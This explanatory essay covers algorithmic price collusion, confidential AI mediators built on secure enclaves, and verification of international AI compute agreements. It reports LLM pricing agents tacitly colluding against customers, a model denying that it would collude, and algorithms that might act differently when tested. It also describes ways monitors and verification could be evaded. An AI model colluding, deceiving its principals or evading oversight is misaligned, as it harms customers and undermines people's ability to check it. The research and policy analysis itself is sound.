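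High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a poor algorithm might fail to learn that a lower price earns more. So the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging $1.78, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price to about $1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the forced cut lowered the first algorithm's long-run profits in more than 95 per cent of cases. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which therefore couldn't punish a cut, priced almost competitively.

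The main weakness of the result is that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years if each period lasted a few minutes. Firms could train them in simulations first, but when the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the share of extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent before recovering.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German law makes petrol prices public, so pricing software can track every rival station's prices, and researchers can observe the prices the software sets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

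Stations do not announce that they have bought such software, so the team inferred it, as Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in an article with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four habits changed within four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. Because stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, the team used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

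Adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, which is hard to explain if the software just predicted demand better, because a monopolist would benefit from that too. In markets where every station adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

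The evidence is indirect, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Assad and colleagues put the increases at 9 and 28 per cent in an early working paper. They could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software, which might have passed information between them. Still, the pattern is what the simulations would predict, and it fits the finding about readable programs that transparency can raise cooperation whether or not anyone else wants it.

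### Language models need no training period

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed the long learning period. They put two agents running on GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a machine.

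The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first. In February 2026, they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2.

| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
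|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | $28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | $1.79 | $27.19 |
| GPT-4, told not to undermine profitability | Higher than with the other instruction, sometimes above $1.92 | Close to the monopoly level |
| Monopoly | $1.92 | $33.75 |

To find out why, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by an average of about four cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore did affect prices, but an effect of this size explains only part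 of the gap.

The researchers tried to weaken the collusion by rewording the agents' instructions to favor early profits over later ones, since in theory a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from a price war. Prices hardly changed, and the agents discussed price wars more often in their notes.

### What the newer experiments change

GPT-5.2 still showed the tendency after two years of progress, although it kept prices not as close to the monopoly level as GPT-4 had under the same instruction. In a 2025 follow-up, Fish and colleagues also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. It extends beyond two sellers setting one price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market between them.

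Sellers' efforts to improve their software could make collusion worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary agents colluded only on average, with unsteady prices. When the researchers automatically refined the agents' instructions for profit, prices became stable and profits more even, and the behaviour carried over to new markets. This weakens Calvano and colleagues' reassuring conclusion that collusion learned in one setting is of little use in another, although it does not show that agents would collude with unfamiliar partners.

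Most of these studies pair identical or very similar agents in highly simplified markets, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, while real sellers differ. Fish and colleagues tested one mixed pairing, giving each seller a different instruction. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price, but the one that was told lower prices increase sales volume earned more than its rival. A firm might therefore prefer that instruction, which would push prices down somewhat.

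There is still little field evidence on language models. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have started to use generative AI for pricing, but according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, such uses are too recent to have produced public data at scale. The German study, which covers an older kind of software, is still the best evidence from a real market.

### RealPage and the limits of the law

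The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords every day. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential information from competing landlords. Clark and Ershov describe similar claims in private lawsuits as "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which rivals coordinate through a common supplier. RealPage replied that its use of the data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

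The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. According to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), the company must stop using landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents, and any confidential data it uses to train the software must be at least a year old. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025) adds that a monitor will oversee RealPage for three years.

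Renters got money from the landlords instead. In October 2026, a judge approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* gives estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. Claims against RealPage continue.

The MortgagePoint reports that the governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and that cities including Philadelphia and Seattle passed ordinances against it.

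The RealPage settlement would not stop the collusion in the simulations, where each seller uses its own software and sees only its rival's public prices. Clark and Ershov say that adopting pricing software independently is legal in most places, even if prices rise as a result. They write that regulators could ban particular pricing rules, such as immediately punishing a rival's price cut, or test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them.

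Language models make both remedies harder. No line of code contains the pricing rule, and small changes in ordinary instructions can alter prices greatly. An honest seller also can't find out whether a model will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. An official at the Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a company can only comply if it can check what its model is doing.

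### The people who are not at the table

In the simulated market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price earns the two sellers about $23 more per period between them and costs their customers about $39, because some pay more and others go without. In principle, the customers could pay the sellers $30 to compete, and everyone would be better off than under collusion. Krier hopes AI agents will make this kind of bargain, but customers who don't know the price is too high have no reason to seek one. Sellers might also learn to raise prices just to be paid to lower them.

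Easier cooperation benefits those who take part, but its effect on others varies. Ending an arms race may make bystanders safer too, while sellers who end a price war leave their customers poorer. Bystanders are better protected if they have a say in the deal. If they don't, they at least need to be able to see it, so that they can sue, change suppliers or encourage a new competitor. Turnover among competitors seems to help. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, collusion weakened most when another seller entered and left the market at random, though the sellers still made well over the competitive profit.

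Optimists reply that outsiders can use the same technology to detect cartels and organise against them. There is good evidence for detection. The German researchers found suspicious pricing using only public data. Calvano and colleagues argue that investigators could also demand a firm's algorithm and test how it responds to a price cut, which nobody can do with a human manager's mind. But investigators would need the legal power to demand the algorithm, and a sophisticated one might behave differently if it can detect the test. Public prices also help the sellers, who need them to spot and punish price cuts.

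The evidence that customers can organise is weaker and so far comes mainly from courts. Renters recovered money from landlords because American law lets a few people sue on behalf of millions and binds everyone who does not opt out. Such suits can organise people who have each lost a modest amount, but they are expensive. The renters' lawyers received about $120 million in fees, a third of the total recovered.

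AI agents that shop for customers might do this more cheaply, but they can also be exploited. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited shopping agents' biases and harmed customers, without any agreement. Even agents that bargained well for their users could harm other people. When Fish and colleagues had language models bid against each other in auctions, some pairs kept their bids well below what the item was worth to them, so the seller earned less.

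Pricing algorithms can already collude, at least in simulations, and they need no court or contract to enforce the collusion because the sellers punish each other. The collusion can break down, but it can also recover. In 92 per cent of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the algorithms returned to their usual high prices from any starting point. Protecting customers still depends on disclosure laws, competition authorities and courts, which are slow. Renters began suing RealPage in 2022, and four years later their claims against the company were still open.

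## Confidential AI auditors and mediators

Some researchers want to build an AI go-between for rivals caught in competition that harms them both. Like RealPage's software, it would handle confidential data from competitors. It would examine both sides' secrets, report only an answer they had agreed to receive, and then erase everything it had read. Rivals could then check facts they now have to take on trust, and keep checking after they had made a deal.

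### Asking about a pause without offering one

Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, are each about to train a more powerful system. Both consider the race dangerous, and each would pause for six months if the other did, but neither wants to say so first. If A offered to pause and B refused, B would learn that A has doubts about its own plans and could tell A's investors and recruits. So both stay silent and go ahead with training.

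Each laboratory would send a confidential mediator an encrypted file containing its private answer, its conditions and any supporting records. The mediator would reply to both with either "pause", followed by the terms, or "no deal".

| A's answer | B's answer | Result | What A learns about B | What B learns about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pause | It is willing | It is willing |
| Yes | No | No deal | It is unwilling | Nothing |
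| No | Yes | No deal | Nothing | It is unwilling |
| No | No | No deal | Nothing | Nothing |

If only A is willing, A can work out that B refused, because A knows its own answer. B learns nothing about A's answer, since the result would have been "no deal" whatever A said. This protects A, because B could have exploited knowing about the offer. With three or more laboratories, a willing laboratory learns only that at least one other refused.

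B could still answer yes with no intention of pausing, to find out whether A is willing. The answer therefore has to bind both sides, for example by making them lose a deposit if they back out. They also have to limit the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from 1,024, so a long series of harmless-looking questions could reveal almost everything in A's file.

Two laboratories can privately compare yes-or-no answers without AI. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two people can find out which of them is richer without either revealing their wealth. But the laboratories' conditions would be in prose. If laboratory A insisted on an exception for safety research, someone would have to judge whether B meant the same thing by it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, point out that standard cryptographic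 tools do not readily handle questions of meaning. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving the job to a capable AI model that keeps no memory between sessions and works under strict limits on what goes in and out.

### Six tools, from easiest to hardest

In 2026, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* described six tools that near-term AI might make possible, ordered roughly by how achievable the authors think they are with present technology.

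| Tool | What it would do | The authors' view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people separately, then draft and revise a proposal | Fairly feasible now |
| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain through a neutral system | Experiments are possible, but not the security that high stakes require |
| Cheap arbitration | Gather evidence, rule on disputes and release money from escrow | Basic versions work, but nobody can yet verify that they are neutral |
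| Background networking | Find people who would gain from working together | Within reach, but privacy is a serious problem |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Decent reliability now, but wider access to data may need new laws |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that a party is keeping a deal without exposing its secrets | Difficult, because the most useful versions need very high reliability |

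The two laboratories would need several of these tools. They would use negotiation to set the terms of the pause and arbitration to settle disputes over whether a particular experiment counts as safety research. The loser of a dispute could pay a small fee for a second review, pay a larger fee to bring in human auditors, and finally go to court. The pause also depends on monitoring, the last tool on the list, to show whether both laboratories have stopped.

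Forethought suggests trying confidential monitoring first in legal audits, financial audits and supply chains. Businesses have good reason to pay for quicker negotiation, but the benefits of monitoring are spread so widely that governments or charities may have to fund it. Forethought gives no dates. It also accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading a mediator, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies.

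They warn that the same tools, especially the confidential ones, could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. If "pause" in the table for the two laboratories becomes "raise prices" or "join the coup", a conspirator can find out who else is willing without approaching anyone who might report it, and a failed attempt leaves no messages for investigators to find. They still favour developing some versions, because the benefits could be very large, other people will probably build the tools anyway, and the rest of society can use them to organise against abuse. They call this an open question. The slow progress of the renters' lawsuits is a reason to doubt the last of these three arguments.

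### Early evidence from the Habermas Machine

The best evidence so far is for facilitation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. In groups of about five, each person wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement.

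To compare the machine with people, the researchers divided 439 participants into 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators were trained and could earn a bonus if their group preferred their statement. The groups chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. In other trials, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first attempt in 64 to 68 per cent of choices. Groups were also less divided after mediation, but not after members only read each other's opinions.

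The machine only modestly outperformed the human mediators, who were ordinary participants, not professionals. Its speed may matter more, since it wrote a statement in seconds while people took several minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the system represented majority and minority views fairly in its first statements but gave minorities too much weight after receiving the criticisms. They also warn that people may not accept a result if they can't see how the model reached it.

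*Habermolt* (2026) notes that such a system still requires people to read, write and come back, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may hinder real deliberation.

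None of this is much evidence about rivals with secrets, because the participants were giving opinions and had little to gain by lying. Tessler and colleagues point out that a mediator that adds up how strongly people feel could reward exaggeration. Exaggerating is harder when the mediator counts rankings instead, as the Habermas Machine does. But a laboratory that wanted a longer pause for its rival than for itself would have much more reason to mislead the mediator than these participants did, and would be much more skilled at it.

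### How a laboratory could trust someone else's computer

The mediator has to run on somebody's machine, and the machine's owner could read both files. The usual solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the owner and can report which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key, so any data left behind is unreadable.

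For the two laboratories, the process would go like this:

1. **Reproducible build.** Both laboratories receive the mediator's source code and turn it into a working program themselves. The build process always produces exactly the same file from the same source, so each can calculate the fingerprint that the genuine program should have.
2. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it. Changing a single character of the program would change its fingerprint.
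3. **Attestation.** Each laboratory sends the enclave a new random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a secret key from the factory.
4. **Verification.** Each laboratory checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with its own. It sends its file only if everything matches.
5. **Answer and deletion.** The mediator compares the files, sends both laboratories the result and shuts down.

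Duddu and He write the signed report as

σ = Sign(secret key; Hash(code), random number)

where the hash is the fingerprint. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The enclave also puts a fresh encryption key in the report, so that A's file can only go to the enclave that A has just checked. Reproducible builds matter because a fingerprint alone shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what the software does.

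*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a forum post, describes a working prototype that combines these parts with an AI auditor, an openly available language model running in an enclave. Both parties sign a plan that sets out the inputs, the exact instructions to the model and the permitted output. Ordinary code can restrict that output to a single yes or no, so even a manipulated model could reveal no more than that in each run. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish, but its developers say it isn't ready for regular use.

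The plan could lapse after six months. A and B could then negotiate a different one, but either could refuse and start training again.

### Showing an idea without giving it away

The economic case for enclaves rests on a problem the economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson identified. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but once the inventor has explained it, the investor can use it without paying. A laboratory's offer to pause poses a similar problem, because a rival can't forget the offer after hearing it.

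*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a sale in which AI agents for both sides meet inside an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the agents bargain, and the enclave deletes everything unless both accept. Suppose the invention is worth $10 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it. In an ordinary negotiation, the inventor doesn't reveal the invention and gets $4 million, while the investor gets nothing. In the enclave, the inventor can safely reveal it, and the two split the extra $6 million equally, which leaves the inventor with $7 million and the investor with $3 million.

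This holds only if stealing the secret doesn't pay. The paper suggests dividing the secret among several enclave providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. Suppose each has a probability p of getting caught, one detection exposes them all, and each would then pay a penalty C. The secret is safe as long as its value is no more than

C × k × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

With a penalty of $100 million and a 30 per cent chance of detection, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth about $43 million. If three providers would have to collude to steal a secret, the limit rises to about $575 million. (One line of the paper's derivation uses a different detection probability, but its final formula matches the one used here.) The calculation assumes that the providers' chances of detection are independent. If one flaw affected all three providers' chips, a thief might need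 to find only that one. A leading laboratory's secrets could also easily be worth more than half a billion dollars.

AI agents may also fail to use the protection. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act as the inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
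|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, which revealed about 71 per cent less. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate this way formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents that couldn't. The models in the disclosure test were not really in an enclave, and some may have been cautious for other reasons. Still, an agent that accepts a stranger's word almost as readily as a successful check is poorly suited to protecting secrets. The two laboratories could avoid this problem by having people write their files.

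### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Trask and colleagues have used an enclave to protect two organisations' secrets at once. Safety testers want to hide their questions from AI companies, which might otherwise train their models on the answers, and the companies want to hide their models' weights. In an earlier pilot in 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions.

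The new pilot used a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and unpublished questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent AI evaluation, ran the test with MLCommons, which owns the benchmark. An enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud held both the model's weights and the questions. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private questions.

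Both sides had code to hide as well as data. The proposed solution lets each side redact parts of its code, while the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Doing this for Gemini's software was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce every build of the operating system exactly, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to place some trust in Google, even though it was hiding its questions from Google.

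The paper cites a 2023 NVIDIA figure, not a result from the pilot, that running in an enclave reduces computing speed by less than 5 per cent. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did. The researchers' next step is to spread a larger model across many chips, but they give no date. The pilot was also simpler than auditing a pause, because AVERI's staff judged the model's answers themselves and no AI system had to read a company's records and decide whether the company was telling the truth.

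### Proof without a trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust hardware. In a simple example of such a proof, Ann wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours without telling him which is red. Bob holds one in each hand, hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob is almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

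In the same way, laboratory B could prove that the agreed auditing model had processed its records and returned "yes, training has stopped", without showing A the records. For large models this is still far too slow. Duddu and He put the time needed to run language models under cryptographic protection, using zero-knowledge proofs or other methods, at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token report would take about 28 hours to write, not counting the time to process the records, which would be much longer than the report.

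A proof also establishes only the properties that someone thought to ask about. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who expects a forklift receives an elephant, because the proof showed only that the product could lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. Even a proof that reveals no details can give away too much. During the Second World War, proof that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped every rival programme. Similarly, a laboratory that proved it could finish a dangerous model within three months would show its rival that such a model was feasible.

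### Who has to be trusted instead

An enclave moves the need for trust to the chip maker. If the maker mishandles its certification keys, or the secrets inside a chip leak, someone could forge an attestation. Trask and colleagues reply that reading a user's data would take collusion between the chip maker and the cloud company, which often have little reason to conspire against a customer. That seems fair for a deal between two American companies, but a Chinese laboratory might not accept an American chip maker's word about a deal with an American rival.

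One answer is to repeat the computation on different machines and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this, along with physical monitoring, until zero-knowledge proofs become practical. If A and B each supplied a chip, neither could secretly change the answer. But both chips would hold both files, so a leak from either chip would be enough to expose both files. The proposal therefore also has to control how information moves between the machines.

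Even if the chip maker is honest, outsiders can sometimes learn about an enclave's protected data from the chip's physical behaviour or from flaws in its design. Duddu and He exclude such attacks from their security claims. Defenders can limit physical access to the machines and reject chips with outdated security software, but it is safest to keep the most valuable secrets out of the enclave. For example, A and B can find out whether both would pause without sending their model weights.

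The auditing model may also make mistakes, favour one side or reveal what it has read. Duddu and He found that models in enclaves can still leak secrets in their answers, and reduced these leaks with extra training and a second program that checks each answer before release. Manipulation is harder to prevent. If the model is openly available, both laboratories can test it for bias, but either could also practise on its own copy until it found wording that fooled the model. Keeping the model secret makes it harder to fool, but prevents at least one side from inspecting it.

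A commenter on the auditor-in-a-box post suggested using five models from companies in five countries and accepting the majority's answer. If each model were wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But if all five were adaptations of one company's model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the vote would hardly help. Many negotiations could then go wrong in the same way or be skewed by that model's biases. The problem is worse for a pause, because the companies that make the most capable models would be the ones pausing.

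An honest laboratory also needs a way to challenge a false alarm. The post's author proposes an appeal in which the accused laboratory shows the auditor further evidence inside the enclave. A public log would record every attempt, so others could see if a laboratory kept altering its evidence until it passed. People would still have to decide how to respond to a confirmed violation. The author gives a lawsuit as an example of a penalty for tampering.

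The hardest problem is false or missing data. An attestation can show that the agreed software ran, but not that B's records are complete. Forethought's auditor would ask for anything that seemed to be missing and report how good its access had been, though Forethought says that an institution which actively manipulates its data is much harder to check than an honest one. Connecting the auditor directly to B's computers would leave less room for tampering. Human inspectors could also visit regularly to check that the connection still works and look for activity that nobody had thought to ask about. Even then, B could stop training in the data centre it had told A about and continue in another. To rule that out, A would need evidence of where B's chips are that doesn't depend on B's own account.

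## Checking what a rival's AI chips are doing

Hidden data centres are a harder problem between states than between laboratories, because a government can order its laboratories, data centres and chip makers to support the same false story.

Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will use more than 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train any one AI model. Each then needs verification, a way to establish that the other is keeping the agreement without relying on its word. If verification works, it reduces both of Fearon's obstacles, because each side can check a fact that the other could otherwise hide, and a promise is easier to believe when someone would notice a breach.

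In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out how states might check rules of this kind. Their working paper, mostly by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They chose to count chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has many other uses, but thousands of AI chips fill a large building and are fairly specialised.

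To be confident that B is complying, A has to establish four things:

1. B's chips really did the work that B declared.
2. The declared work was within the rules.
3. B's known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
4. B has no large hidden data centres.

A government that wanted to cheat would try to get past the weakest of the four checks. If A would catch 99 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, B would build a hidden data centre, and A's chance of catching B would be 20 per cent.

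### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer would ideally cover all four points, so that the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips sign a record of the models, data and code they ran | Versions exist, but attackers can probably get round them |
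| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Readings show more work, or different work, than B declared | Installers could fit them to existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden sites or false declarations | Ready to use |
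| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers reveal a lie | Simple, with precedents in arms control |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking reveal secret projects | States already do this |

The signed records in the first layer rely on attestation, as do the secure enclaves described earlier, but here the chip's owner may be a hostile government that also controls the chip's designer. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after the chip is made.

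Several mediocre layers of verification can work well in combination. If each of the six had a 40 per cent chance of catching a particular violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one caught it would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 per cent. For the three layers that depend on people, the chance would be 78 per cent. But a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three at once, so the true figure would probably be lower. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these three layers is unclear, and they give no probabilities for any of the six.

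### Finding the chips

To see how the technical checks would work together, suppose B declares that one laboratory will train a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, using 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just within the limit.

A's inspectors can visit the address B has given them, count the chips and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. Finding chips that B has not mentioned is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Smaller sites are easier to mistake for ordinary buildings.

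Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI to show how much the public doesn't know about AI chips. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch identified the data centres that house 15 per cent. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but that doesn't reveal where the chips are. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and sales records could do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

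New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it left and follow it to a monitored site. If that worked, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

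Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that many of the measures are variations on the same few ideas. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance. Only four include monitoring devices attached to the chips, and only one would require states to move their chips into monitored facilities. The proposals focus more on watching known sites than on finding hidden ones.

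### Recording what goes in and out

Once A knows where the 10,000 chips are, it can watch their connections to the outside world. B's laboratory has to send data in and bring the finished model out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would keep a tamper-proof record of everything that passes through it.

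The gateway calculates a fingerprint of each piece of data, much as an enclave does for its software. A receives only the fingerprints, and B keeps the data. Later, A picks fingerprints at random and asks B to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where software checks it without showing it to A's inspectors. If B has misreported a fraction f of its records, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the misreporting. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

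B might try to hide a message in details that the fingerprints don't capture, such as the timing of data packets. The gateway therefore evens out the timing and overwrites the optional parts of each packet's label with random numbers. A and B generate those numbers together, so neither can choose them.

Neither country has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A passive piece of glass splits the light in the cable that carries the fingerprints to A, so B sees everything A receives and can confirm that no secrets are leaving.

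Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design. They expect a demonstration model to cost roughly what it costs to employ a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. They assume that inspectors have ruled out any other connection to the site, and they leave open how to stop people from hiding information in ordinary requests to an AI system.

The gateway is meant to stop B from getting the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, though it would not stop the computation itself. The gateway would make it hard to smuggle out a whole trained model, because the file is very large, but it helps less if B can run the hidden model inside the data centre and only has to get a short answer out.

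Taps inside the data centre could monitor the computation more directly, but they would produce a huge amount of data. A tap between servers might capture 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and the links between individual chips carry even more. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest recording random samples, but they say nobody has yet solved the problem of verifying from those samples that the chips ran the declared program and nothing else.

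### Rerunning parts of the work

A's inspectors can next check whether the declared training would produce the model that B presents. During training, a laboratory regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. The inspectors can choose two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on a computer that both sides have secured, and see whether the result approximately matches the second copy.

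Suppose the laboratory saves enough copies to divide the run into 1,000 segments, and a tenth of the segments are false. If inspectors rerun 30 segments chosen at random, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. This takes about 3 per cent as much computing as the original run.

Rerunning a computation can give slightly different results even when no one has cheated, because computers round numbers and the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues think these differences are manageable. In some training experiments, the differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, and laboratories can make finished models give exactly repeatable answers.

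A more serious worry is that a laboratory could forge records that pass the rerun even though the training never happened that way. One defence is to require a verifiably random starting point and order of training data, so the laboratory can't choose either to suit a forgery. Another is to check each saved copy of the model against the data it was supposedly just trained on, because models memorise their most recent examples best. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. Random ordering also can't be used when the model generates its own examples during training, so inspectors would need other ways to check that the laboratory had not manipulated those examples.

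### Measuring the electricity

Rerunning shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors can compare the computing time available with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a program achieves. For large training runs it is commonly around 50 per cent. Suppose each of B's chips has a peak speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 50 per cent utilisation, the declared 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations should take 15 million chip-hours. But 10,000 chips running for 90 days supply 21.6 million, which leaves 6.6 million unexplained. If B used those to train the same model, the total would be about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the limit.

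B might have a good excuse if its software achieved a utilisation of only 35 per cent, because the declared run would then have used nearly all the available time. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could help B's engineers reach the expected efficiency, which would remove the excuse and save B money. Inspectors could also check the pattern of electricity use, which differs between kinds of work.

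Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested how much a chip's supply current reveals about its workload. A probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model learned what the current looked like during permitted activity (answering requests or sitting idle), then flagged any five-second stretch that looked different.

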